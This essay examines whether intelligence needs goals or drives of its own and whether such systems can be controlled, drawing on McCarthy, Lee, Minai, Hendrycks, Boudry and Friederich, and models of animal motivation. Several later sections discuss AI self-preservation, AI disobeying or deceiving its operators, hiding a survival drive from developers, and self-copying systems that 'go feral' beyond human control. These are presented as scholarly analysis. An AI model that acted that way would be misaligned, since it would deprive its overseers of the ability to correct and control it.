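# Does Intelligence Need Goals of Its Own, and Could a System That Has Them Be Controlled?

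## What is being asked, and what counts as a goal

Philosophers, biologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a system needs goals of its own to be intelligent. A hungry dog that sees meat through a wire fence may turn away from the meat and walk round the end of the fence to get it. The dog needs food, and that need moves it to find another way when the direct one is blocked. A chess program also gets round obstacles, and can win by answering each defence its opponent tries. But the program needs nothing, and losing does it no harm. Some people take the dog as the model of intelligence and regard the chess program as a tool. Others take the chess program as proof that a system can solve problems without needs like the dog's.

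A goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, even if the usual route is blocked and the system has to take another. A chess program has a supplied goal, one that comes from outside the system, through a designer, a training signal or an instruction. A dog has a goal of its own, one that arises from the system's needs or its endorsement of the goal. A drive, such as hunger or curiosity, is the standing internal state behind such a goal. It makes some outcomes matter to the system and pushes it to act. Motivation is broader and covers whatever starts, directs, energises and sustains action towards a goal, whether or not the system feels it.

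The answer matters for control because, if intelligence requires goals of its own, any very capable machine will have aims that may conflict with its operators'. If supplied goals are enough, that conflict is avoidable in principle, though a badly chosen goal could still cause it.

### Three claims

"Intelligence needs goals" can mean at least three things. The historical claim is that intelligence arose in animals that wanted things and had to overcome obstacles to get them. The constitutive claim is that nothing without goals counts as intelligent, however well it performs. The practical claim is that a system without drives will not become competent, or will not stay competent when its surroundings change. Fossils and animal behaviour bear on the historical claim, but much less on the constitutive claim, which depends on what we mean by intelligence and on possible counterexamples. Engineers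 can test the practical claim directly by building a system without drives and seeing how well it performs.

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. Goals are not sufficient for intelligence. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poisons, but few people would call it intelligent. The dispute is about whether goals are necessary. Evolution is weak evidence on this question, because it shows one way of arriving at intelligence without ruling out others. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, treats this as a problem of sample size. Bakshi considers human intelligence the only instance of general intelligence available for study, and so counts a property as a requirement only if any general intelligence would need it, not merely because humans have it. This precaution is sound even if current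 AI systems are also generally intelligent and there is more than one instance to study.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist often credited with naming the field of AI, made a similar distinction much earlier. In a note to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he guessed that a Martian or a machine would need intellectual structures like ours because it would have similar problems to solve. But human motivation seemed to him to have many accidental features that Martians might lack and programmers would not be inclined to copy. He gave this as an opinion and did not argue for it there.

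### Four senses of having a goal

The meaning of both the constitutive and the practical claim depends on what "having a goal" means, and writers on the subject use the phrase in at least four senses.

- *Ascribed goal.* Talk of a goal is a useful way to describe and predict the behaviour. McCarthy's example in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) is the remark that the dog wants to go out. The speaker conveys something informative about the dog without claiming that the dog can form the thought "I want to go out".
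- *Training objective.* Designers adjusted the system until it scored well on some measure. An image classifier, a program that labels photographs, has gone through a great many small corrections, each of which tended to reduce its errors. When it is running it makes no attempt to reduce errors. It labels the photograph and stops.
- *Represented target.* The system contains a description of the state to reach and works out actions that lead there. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, describes planning programs that start from facts about the effects of actions, facts about the present situation and a statement of a goal, and generate a strategy from these, usually a sequence of actions.
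- *Stake.* The outcome matters to the system itself. A dog that does not eat weakens and eventually dies, and presumably it feels hungry in the meantime.

A system that plans towards a represented target needs some way to predict outcomes and compare them. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which an agent uses to rank the outcomes it could bring about. In a traditional chess program, the rules of the game serve as the world model. The program uses them to generate the positions that would follow from each legal move, then from each of the opponent's replies, and so on. It can rarely search to the end of the game, so it scores the positions where its search stops by how promising they look, then picks the move with the best result against the opponent's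 strongest replies. McCarthy reckoned that beating a world champion mainly by such brute force requires examining about 200 million positions per second. The program's scores serve the same function as a human player's desire to win, at least in choosing a move.

A thermostat has a goal in some of the four senses but not in others. The one in McCarthy's 1979 paper turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that this was partly a provocation, and that people can understand thermostats well without ascribing beliefs or goals to them. The thermostat therefore has an ascribed goal, but it has no training objective, because a designer fixed how it works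 and it learned nothing. Its setting is a target in a very weak sense, but it does no planning. It has no stake, because a cold room does it no harm.

The upstairs rooms of McCarthy's own house grew too hot because a stuck valve kept the controller from turning off the flow of hot water. The household worked around the fault by shutting down the whole system, letting the house cool and then warming both floors together. The heating system was physically capable of doing the same, but it could not plan a workaround because it had no information that its action had failed and no second method to try.

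More elaborate machines can also appear to have goals they lack. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay from the web forum LessWrong, describes a robot that reacts to blue areas in its camera image by destroying the objects there. An observer might think its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world. But the robot would roll past a grey factory that makes blue paint, because it reacts only to blue in the image, whereas a system that had this goal and knew something about factories would stop and deal with it.

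### Is the goal in the system or in the description?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error who in 2025 denied that language models have goals, had proposed a general answer to the thermostat problem in *The Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2016). He asked how anyone can know whether a system has a goal, and turned to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes three stances a person can take towards a system. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* explains them with everyday examples. In the physical stance, a person looks at the system's parts and how they interact. In the design stance, they rely on what the system is for, as people do when they predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or circuits. In the intentional stance, they ascribe beliefs and goals to the system and expect it to do what it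 thinks will achieve those goals.

For Sutton, a goal-seeking system is one that people understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Whether a system has a goal therefore depends on the observer as well as the system. The resident of a house does best to think of the thermostat as keeping the room at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about the metal strip and the wires, and neither is mistaken.

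McCarthy made two points in 1979 that partly answer the objection that this makes goals a product of ignorance, so that a thermostat loses its goal as soon as somebody opens the case. First, thermostats measure and represent temperature in different ways, but the same three beliefs and the same goal fit all of them, so the description captures a regularity that someone inspecting a single mechanism would miss. Second, the description does not fit everything that is complicated. Cars are more complex than thermostats, he pointed out, but it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them.

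The proposal works well for prediction, but it doesn't address whether a system has anything at stake. Treating the thermostat as if it wanted warmth can be as useful to the resident as treating the dog as if it wanted meat, and that usefulness doesn't show whether anything matters to either of them.

### Definitions that build goals in

McCarthy's best-known definition, in the 2007 article, is that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes resources such as money. The web essay *playing taboo with intelligence* imagines someone who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates, which greatly increases their ability to achieve goals but doesn't change their intelligence. McCarthy was more guarded in a short 1983 note, *Defining intelligence*, where he wrote that an intelligent entity is good at deciding what to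 do assuming that it "has" "goals". He put both words in quotation marks to show that they get their meaning only together with other terms in a theory.

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered some seventy definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they then extracted what they took to be the essential features and gave them mathematical form. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

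The formal version uses the framework of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error which actions bring more reward. The reward is a number that marks how good an outcome was. In slightly simplified notation the measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, a rule for choosing actions given everything it has observed so far, and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed bound. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Simple environments count for more, but an agent has to do well in a great many to get a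 high score. A program that can only play chess would collect reward in environments that resemble chess and little elsewhere. The formula is better read as a definition than as a test, because nobody can calculate the score exactly without a general method for finding the shortest program for every environment, and no such method exists.

The reward in this framework comes from the environment, and the agent does not have to generate it or need it for anything. Legg and Hutter therefore build a goal into their definition of intelligence, but the goal is supplied from outside the agent. Reward is a signal that shapes learning, whereas a utility function ranks outcomes when the agent chooses. A system that learned from rewards may finish training with good habits but no internal description of the reward, in which case it has a training objective without a represented target.

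The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure in 2019. In Bakshi's summary, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills from little experience, not counting the skills it already has. Chollet put the idea into practice with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. This definition does not explicitly require goals. Each task does need a goal, in the sense of a standard of success, but the person who sets the puzzle provides it, so a solver is not marked down for having no interest in the puzzles.

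The choice among these definitions can settle the constitutive claim before anyone examines a machine. Under McCarthy's definition, or Legg and Hutter's, a system that could pursue no goal would not be intelligent, because both define intelligence in terms of achieving goals. Supplied goals are enough to satisfy these definitions. If the definition also required a stake, the chess program would not be intelligent, however many games it won. An argument that starts from intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and concludes that an intelligent machine must want something for itself therefore changes the meaning of "goal" partway through. It needs another premise. That premise could be the practical claim that only a system with something at stake will keep looking for ways round its obstacles, which would need evidence.

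### Whose goals?

McCarthy's definition does not say whether the goals must be the agent's own. Readers sometimes add that they need not be, since an intelligent servant is conceivable, and his other writings support this reading fairly consistently. In 1983 he urged designers to treat a program as the user's servant and leave the user in control of it. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) asked what a robot must know about its own mind to accomplish the tasks humans will give it. In slides from a talk, McCarthy (2004) predicted "smart robot servants".

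He also gave reasons for keeping human motivation out of such machines. The blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011) reprints a passage from the 1995 paper in which he argues that human-like emotions don't automatically come with human-level intelligence. A designer could add them, for instance with a numerical level of fear that controls which ideas enter the robot's short-term memory, but this would take a special effort, and he thought it a bad idea. He also wanted robots to lack the human tendency for subgoals to become independent of the larger goal that gave rise to them, as can happen when children learn ideas of good and bad to please their parents. His example suggests one way a goal that began as somebody else's could become a system's own.

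The comparison with a servant shows that intelligence can work for another's goals, but it leaves open whether intelligence could do so without goals of its own, since human servants work to meet their own needs, such as food and wages. McCarthy's planning program is better evidence because it has only the stated goal. But the planning programs he knew worked in narrow domains, and a defender of the practical claim can reply that broadly competent systems are different.

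In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people determine a robot's goals even when they specify only how it acquires its intelligence, because robots exist only if people decide to build them. But an outside origin cannot by itself stop a goal from being a system's own. People got their hunger from natural selection and many of their values from their parents, and hardly anyone concludes that these are not their own. Ownership must depend on something else, perhaps the goal's connection with the system's needs or the system's endorsement of it, and theories of ownership differ on which.

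## The argument that intelligence evolved to serve an animal's needs

The usual case for tying intelligence to a system's own needs starts from evolution. Its defenders word it in different ways, but the steps are roughly these:

1. Organisms have needs. They must get energy, avoid injury and reproduce, or their line dies out.
2. Obstacles stand between organisms and what they need. Food may be scarce or hard to reach, and rivals and predators get in the way.
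3. Natural selection favoured flexible problem-solving because it helped animals overcome these obstacles.
4. So intelligence without needs would have nothing to work for and nothing to shape it.

The first three steps are historical and broadly sound, although needs alone did not produce intelligence. Bacteria also have needs, and have met them for billions of years with largely fixed responses. A brain uses a lot of energy, so flexible problem-solving benefits an animal only where fixed responses fail often enough to justify that energy.

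The conclusion is about more than how intelligence evolved. It claims that no outcome counts as success for a system that has nothing to work for, and that a system never acquires the ability to solve problems unless something shapes it. An engineer could try to answer the first claim by stating a goal that defines success, and the second by training the system to solve problems.

### Four versions

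The psychologist Keith Hayes proposed an early version of this argument in *Genes, Drives, and Intellect* (1962). In his view, the intelligence people display is simply an accumulation of learned facts and skills. What they inherit is a set of tendencies to do things that lead to learning, which he called experience-producing drives. A child who feels driven to take a clock apart will learn more about clocks than a child who never touches one, and such differences add up over the years.

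Hayes also assumed that people, and even different species, do not differ in their capacity to learn, though he admitted that this was a bold and perhaps untestable assumption. Bouchard and Johnson (2020), in *Keith Hayes’ Experience-Producing Drives*, accept much of his theory but doubt this part. Genes influence how people acquire conditioned fears, for instance, and selective breeding can change how well fruit flies learn. Bouchard and Johnson suggest that drives and learning capacity may multiply each other's effects. If so, a very able animal with hardly any drive to explore would learn very little. But in this theory a drive affects learning by selecting experience, and things other than an animal's own drives can also select experience. For example, the people who train a language model, a program that learns from text by predicting what comes next, choose the text it learns from.

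Daeyeol Lee, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, defines intelligence as life's capacity to solve complex problems in many environments in order to replicate itself (The Next Web, 2021). In a podcast interview about his book, Brain Inspired's *BI 080 Daeyeol Lee* (2020), he explains that whether a problem is solved depends on whose problem it is. He wanted a criterion that did not vary with the observer, and he chose life itself because only some solutions are compatible with a living thing continuing. He accepts that bacteria are therefore intelligent, though much less so than people. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Q&A* (2020), he describes machines that work on human problems as only "surrogates of human intelligence".

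Lee uses the economic theory of principal–agent relationships to describe how brains relate to genes. In such a relationship, a principal delegates a job to an agent who knows more about the situation. For example, an insurance company can't watch how its customers drive, so it sets terms that give them a reason to drive carefully. Genes act too slowly to steer an animal from moment to moment. In Lee's account, they specify what sort of outcome the brain should seek, such as good food or a mate, and leave the choice of actions to the brain. He compares this to a Mars rover, whose onboard software would be pointless if people on Earth drove it with a joystick. The drawback of delegating is that the agent can act against the principal, as people do when they use contraception. Lee treats talk of genes delegating as shorthand, since evolution is a blind process.

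Lee (2021), in *Birth of intelligence*, thinks principal-agent theory fits people and AI as well as genes and brains, with people as the AI's principal. He writes that present AI is not truly intelligent because it solves problems that people chose for it, and that a truly intelligent AI "must have its own goals". But on his account the brain also got its goals from its principal, the genes, and he does not think that makes animals less intelligent. He could reply that a brain is tied to its genes in a way that a chess program is not tied to its programmer, since evolution eliminates brains that prevent their own genes from replicating.

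Lee's criterion also has trouble with particular cases. A mathematician who stays childless to finish a proof has done badly by the standard of replication, however good the proof. Lee can answer that genes do better on average with brains that are free to make such choices. But then the criterion applies to brains in general and doesn't settle whether the proof is intelligent. Lee introduced it to settle such cases, because, as he told Johns Hopkins Medicine, there would otherwise be no objective way to decide whether a particular solution is intelligent.

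The philosopher Oisin Deery addresses machines more directly. In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* (2020), he argues that survival needs shape the intelligence of an evolved species more fundamentally than anything else does, and that its intelligence should be measured by those needs. Evolution has not shaped artificial systems, so their designers would have to provide an equivalent, either by representing it explicitly or by replicating it. Deery finds it unclear how anyone could do this with classical programming, deep learning (training large networks of simple units on data) or a combination of the two. He concludes only that people cannot at present build machines that are intelligent in anything like the way that members of an evolved species are, which allows that a machine might be intelligent in some other way.

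The most recent of the four versions, *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025), is also the most concerned with control. It defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf in almost any situation it meets. Minai argues that such an agent needs drives to succeed in a hazardous and changing world. On this account, the most basic drive is self-preservation, which gives rise to more specific ones such as risk avoidance and dominance-seeking.

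Minai's example is a robot that waits at tables. A person can give it an overall goal, but nobody can foresee everything that will happen in a restaurant, so the robot has to work out its own sub-goals. Minai infers that the robot needs autonomy, creativity and self-motivation, and that these same attributes would enable it to deceive and disobey. Minai concludes that complete control of such agents is impossible even in principle. The best people can hope for is "bounded alignment", in which the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. People expect about the same of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

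The waiter example supports a weaker conclusion than this. A robot that finds its usual way to a table blocked must choose another, which requires forming a sub-goal that nobody gave it. It needs to care about its own survival only because a broken robot can't serve soup, and serving soup is a goal its owner supplied. Minai's stronger conclusion depends on the words "on its own behalf" in the definition, and anyone who accepts those words has already agreed that a general intelligence serves itself.

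### What an origin can show

Intelligence may have evolved to serve an animal's needs without still depending on them. Insects, birds and bats evolved flight because it helped them survive and breed, but aeroplanes fly although they do neither. Abilities also extend beyond the uses that selection favoured. People do astronomy with brains that evolved long before knowing the distance to a star could help anyone survive or breed.

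Lee accepts part of this. He told Brain Inspired that steam engines, combustion engines and nuclear power all produce mechanical energy, and he sees no reason why memory or object recognition couldn't also run on different kinds of hardware. He denies only that a machine could have all the properties of intelligence without being alive. His question about solutions is the best reason for treating intelligence as a whole differently from its parts. We can see whether a machine is in the air, but to tell whether it has solved a problem, we have to know what would count as a solution. This is a good argument that intelligence requires some standard of success, but the standard can come from outside the system, as it does in Chollet's puzzles.

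Another weakness of the animal evidence is that it all comes from one tree of life. Crows, octopuses and apes developed much of their cleverness independently, which helps biologists learn which conditions favour intelligence. But all three inherited metabolism and reproduction from common ancestors, so they all have needs. To test whether intelligence depends on needs, a researcher would have to compare creatures that have them with creatures that don't, and every known organism has them. Bakshi's warning about generalising from humans alone therefore applies to animals as a whole. Lee himself says that nobody will know whether life has to use nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, until someone finds life with a different chemical basis. His claim that intelligence requires life calls for the same caution.

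In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun drew the opposite conclusion about machines from the evolutionary story. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they describe intelligence as an adaptation like horns or claws, which helps an animal reach its goals but does not provide them. Natural selection gave animals both survival instincts and the means to act on them. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve such an instinct. Zador and LeCun conclude that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in AI, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

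The evidence that Zador and LeCun give is mostly about dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live largely alone, though males of both species sometimes fight over mates. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. This is reasonable evidence that an intelligent species need not seek dominance. It can't show that intelligence is separable from a survival instinct, because elephants and orangutans have both. To argue that, Zador and LeCun have to rely on the fact that machines have a different history from animals. But this removes only one source of a survival instinct. A system could pick up something similar from the writings of people who fear death, or it could have reason to protect itself because it can't achieve its goal once somebody has switched it off.

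### Can training do the work of selection?

A defender of the evolutionary argument can still say that something has to shape an intelligence, and that in every known case it was the struggle to survive. But natural selection has no aims. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, set out the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: individuals in a population vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring tend to inherit the difference. None of this requires anyone to want the result. If a process without wants could shape animal intelligence, the process that shapes a machine's intelligence doesn't need wants either. Training, like natural selection, builds up many small improvements, so the comparison is worth taking seriously. Lee goes further and calls learning and evolution fundamentally the same process on two timescales.

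Animals had needs as they evolved, even though selection had none, but those needs are different from the standard by which selection sorts animals. A dog wants meat and has no interest in how many copies of its genes exist. A training objective corresponds to reproductive success, and a trained system may or may not also contain something that corresponds to hunger. Selection produced hunger because animals that felt it left more offspring. Training might likewise produce an internal drive if that improved the system's score, but this is not guaranteed.

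Deery's doubt about finding an equivalent for evolution is stronger as a point about breadth. An animal's life tests all its abilities together. A fox that hunts well but can't keep warm leaves no cubs. A training objective tests only what the designers chose to measure, and the system may be bad at everything else. Experiments can partly settle how broad the objective must be. Minai, who regards language models as passive systems without drives, grants that their reasoning has improved as they have grown. So training can produce at least some of the abilities that survival produced in animals.

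Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, give a more general answer. They call survival "just a difficult and long-spanning goal". They argue that keeping a body going in a changing world is hard enough to require intelligence, but that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could be as demanding. They broadly agree with an earlier proposal by Silver and colleagues that maximising a rich enough reward is all that intelligent behaviour requires, but add that the reward must have some connection with usefulness in the real world.

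Ma and Narayanan still count motivation among four requirements for intelligence, together with prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. A system that only predicts has no basis for preferring one state to another. To act towards a goal, it must rank states as better or worse, and something must direct it towards the better ones. The ranking also has to refer to things outside the symbols the system manipulates, a connection they call grounding. But somebody else can supply the ranking. They regard the ability to invent new goals as a human trait that intelligence does not require, and they think an "uncaring computer algorithm" that merely follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

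They illustrate this with an imaginary language model that runs on a server, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and uses the internet. A cooperative person gives it a goal, such as earning a set sum of money by a deadline. The person will carry out direct instructions, such as passing a website's check for automated visitors, but contributes no ideas. The model could look for programming jobs or write small programs to sell, then compare the returns and put more effort into whatever pays best.

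Such an agent would have obstacles to overcome but no needs of its own. Ma and Narayanan even assume that computing power and energy are so abundant that running it costs practically nothing. This keeps the example simple, but it also removes the scarcity that, in the evolutionary story, made intelligence worth having. A defender of that story could say that without scarcity the agent would waste its effort or give up too early. A thought experiment can't settle this, because Ma and Narayanan decide what happens in it. The example does show that it is coherent to imagine an agent that is given a goal and faces real obstacles to it, and that "nothing to work for" is too strong a description of a system without needs.

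In this debate, "need" can also mean either something a system requires to keep running or something it acts to get for itself. Lee points out that a self-replicating machine would wear out and would have to find energy and spare parts, so it would face fundamentally the same problems as living things. A server that never replicates also wears out and requires electricity, but technicians look after it. If needs explain intelligence, they must be needs that a system acts to meet. Engineers could build a machine that looked for its own charging point and ordered its own spare parts, and it would have needs in this sense without replicating.

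### Could selection make machines selfish?

Zador and LeCun's reassurance depends on AI systems not being subject to natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that they already are. Boudry's essay *The Selfish Machine* (2025) explains how Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, they form lines of descent such as GPT-2 to GPT-3, and the successful ones survive in the market while the rest disappear. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives. Hendrycks therefore expects competition to produce AI systems that are selfish and seek dominance.

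Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold but deny that selfishness follows from them. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, since dogs vary, their traits are heritable, and some have far more puppies than others. But people decide which dogs breed, and they have mostly favoured obedience and removed aggressive animals. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs bred those instead. Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness tends to come from blind selection, in which nobody with foresight chooses. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. A domesticated system can still be dangerous, since an army might select AI systems for how well they kill.

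Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that selection could produce selfish AI if the systems "go feral", as escaped farm animals do. On their account this would take several conditions together:

- AI systems copy themselves without human supervision, much as computer viruses do.
- The copies differ from one another, and each passes on most of its traits to its own copies.
- They compete for resources such as computing time and money, and some leave more copies than others as a result.
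- No person or AI system with foresight controls which variants survive.

The last condition matters because very capable AI systems might plan their own development after escaping human control. Boudry and Friederich point out that this would not be blind selection either. It would not necessarily be safer for people, since the outcome of breeding depends on what the breeder wants, and the breeder would be an AI system.

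Selection by people has a weakness too, because breeders can only act on traits they detect. An AI system that already wished to survive, and knew how its developers selected among systems, might hide that wish. Boudry and Friederich grant this but answer that such deception presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For selection to be the cause, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. This answers Hendrycks's argument, but it does not rule out a selfish system that arises in some other way and then passes its developers' tests.

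Competition could also lead companies to release systems that none of them would have chosen to build. Boudry replies that customers want safe products, and that aviation became much safer in a fiercely competitive market. The bombing of a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became very safe, which he attributes in large part to public fear of radiation. These cases are only partly encouraging. Air crashes are widely reported, but customers can't avoid faults they don't know about. Nuclear power also became safe more because of frightened citizens and strict regulation than because companies competed for customers.

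Boudry adds that domestication has never removed the survival instinct from animals. Cattle and pigs still struggle when people try to kill them, even after thousands of years of breeding. But breeders had to start with wild animals that already had the instinct, while AI developers don't have to start with systems that have it. This supports Zador and LeCun's view that a system can be intelligent without a survival instinct. It also means that AI systems will remain without one only under certain conditions, including that people keep control of how the systems reproduce.

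### Does control depend on reproduction?

Lee writes that people will remain the principal, and control the behaviour of AI, as long as computers do not physically reproduce themselves. He compares computers to the brain, which cannot replicate itself and so continues to act as an agent of the genes. He warns people who want to remain the principal against creating machines that can reproduce without human intervention.

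His own account of the brain is evidence against the reassuring half of this. Brains do not replicate themselves, yet people use contraception, which keeps their genes from being passed on. Genes control brains only in the long run and on average, because animals that avoid reproducing leave few descendants. That would be too little control for the operators of a power station, who would want an AI system to follow instructions today. A system can disobey an instruction whether or not it can reproduce.

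Lee's condition that the reproduction be physical is also too narrow. A program that spread from one computer to another without permission would be feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense, even though the computers were made in factories and did not reproduce. Conversely, cows reproduce physically but remain under human control because farmers decide which of them breed. People need to control the copying of both software and machines.

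Lee told Brain Inspired that he is still unsure what to make of machines that repair themselves, which fall between his categories. He took the question from the film *Automata* (2014), in which people have made it illegal for robots to repair themselves. A robot's desire to repair itself, he says, could interfere with human interests. This could happen even if the robot never made another robot.

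## What drives contribute to a decision, and what is lost without them

Whether a machine could manage without drives depends partly on what drives do for animals. Some researchers have modelled how a need changes behaviour. Others have studied people and animals whose injuries or genetic changes disrupt part of that process.

### From a need to an action

An animal has to keep variables such as its temperature and blood sugar within the range its body needs, a process called homeostasis. When one of them leaves its range, some outcomes become more valuable to the animal and others less. For example, rats normally avoid very salty food, but after a salt-free diet they may seek out a salty solution. The 2019 paper *Neural networks with motivation* defines motivation mathematically as this effect of need on the perceived value of a reward.

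That definition is narrow, because a need also affects how hard an animal works and how long it keeps going. Experimenters measure effort by requiring a rat to do more work for each successive reward and noting when it gives up. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) cites experiments in which rats kept working longer when they were hungrier or the reward was bigger.

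Persisting at work for a reward is partly separate from both starting the work and liking the reward. In *Implication of dorsostriatal D3 receptors in motivational processes*, researchers blocked one type of receptor for dopamine, a chemical messenger, in a brain region called the dorsal striatum. The animals began working for sugar water as usual but did not keep it up. They still drank the sugar water and preferred it when given a choice of two bottles, so liking it less was not the reason they stopped working.

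The animal then learns from the result of its action. A rat that finds food at the end of one tunnel will try that tunnel sooner the next time it is hungry. A light that regularly comes on before food arrives also acquires some of the food's value. A machine might need a substitute for only some of these effects.

### Does a drive have to be felt?

In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri suggests that in people a single neural process produces both the feeling of hunger and the search for food, so the feeling only seems to cause the search. His example is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons. A hungry worm becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food, much as a hungry person becomes more willing to walk several blocks in the cold. Suri allows that the worm may have some faint experience, but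 he finds it hard to imagine that it has the rich feeling people mean when they say they are motivated. If he is right, a machine could be motivated without feeling anything.

Matty, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *Intestine-to-neuronal signaling alters risk-taking behaviors in food-deprived Caenorhabditis elegans*, put worms on a plate where a strip of toxic copper sulphate separated them from a drop of diacetyl, whose odour worms associate with food. Only about 20% of well-fed worms crossed the copper. More crossed after two hours without food, and the effect was greatest at three hours. After three hours back on food, the worms behaved like well-fed worms again. The behaviour changed before their fat stores had measurably shrunk. Matty and colleagues traced the signal to the intestine, which probably releases an insulin-like peptide that affects the neurons.

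Hunger mainly made copper less of a deterrent to the worms. Without copper on the plate, hungry worms were generally no more attracted to diacetyl than well-fed ones, and they moved more slowly. When Matty and colleagues replaced the copper with table salt or quinine, hungry worms did not cross more readily, so hunger did not make them more willing to cross obstacles in general.

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a further part of the mechanism in *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*. Fasting makes certain serotonin-releasing neurons more sensitive to food odours, and a harmful gut bacterium can override the effect of fasting on the worm's decisions. The increased sensitivity is hard to reconcile with the unchanged attraction to diacetyl, although neurons can respond more strongly to an odour without the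 worm approaching it any faster.

The worm shows that a need can change an animal's priorities through very simple machinery. It is weaker evidence about people, because the human brain may use feelings to do what the worm does without them. But Suri's claim about machines requires only that needs can somehow change priorities without feeling, even if that isn't how it happens in people.

### Reward as a fall in drive

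Keramati and Gutkin's model puts the path from need to action into mathematical form. It describes the state of the body as a list of variables, each with a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive is the distance of the body's state from the set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|^n)^(1/m)

H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the present level of one variable and hᵢ* is its set point. The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If a meal or some other outcome changes the variables by an amount K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

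r = D(H) − D(H + K)

In a simple example, the only variable is an energy level with a set point of 10, and the drive is the squared distance between the energy level and the set point (n = 2 and m = 1). A piece of food adds 2 units of energy.

| Level before eating | Drive before | Level after eating | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −4 |

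The same food is worth five times as much at level 4 as at level 8. At level 10 it is a punishment, because it takes the animal past its set point. The animal doesn't have to store a separate value of food for every degree of hunger, since it can work out the value from its present state and the size of the meal.

The curved shape of the drive also makes the animal cautious. At level 4, a guaranteed 2 units brings a reward of 20. An even chance of 4 units or nothing provides the same energy on average, but the reward is either 32 or 0, which averages 16. Keramati and Gutkin relate this caution to survival, since a rare but severe shortage can kill an animal that would survive many small ones.

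Needs can also compete. With m = 1, the animal's thirst has no effect on the reward from food, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the figures in the table stay the same for an animal that has no other need. But if the animal at level 8 is also 3 units short of water, the same food reduces its drive only from about 9.85 to 9, so the reward falls from 4 to about 0.85. This fits evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a calcium shortage reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

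Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable require the same behaviour, provided that the animal discounts future rewards, counting them for less the later they come. Suppose an animal at level 8 can either eat and reach 10 at once or starve down to 2 and then eat its way up to 10. If reward is the reduction in squared distance from 10, the direct route gains 4. Without discounting, the detour loses 60 and then gains 64, so its total is also 4, even though a real animal might die on the way. If the second step counts for 10% less than the first, the detour is worth −2.4 and the animal avoids it.

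### Learning ahead of the need

The model revives the drive-reduction theory of the psychologist Clark Hull, which dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Critics objected that animals often act before they have any deficit to reduce. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. The fall in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up beforehand made the coming deviation from normal temperature smaller.

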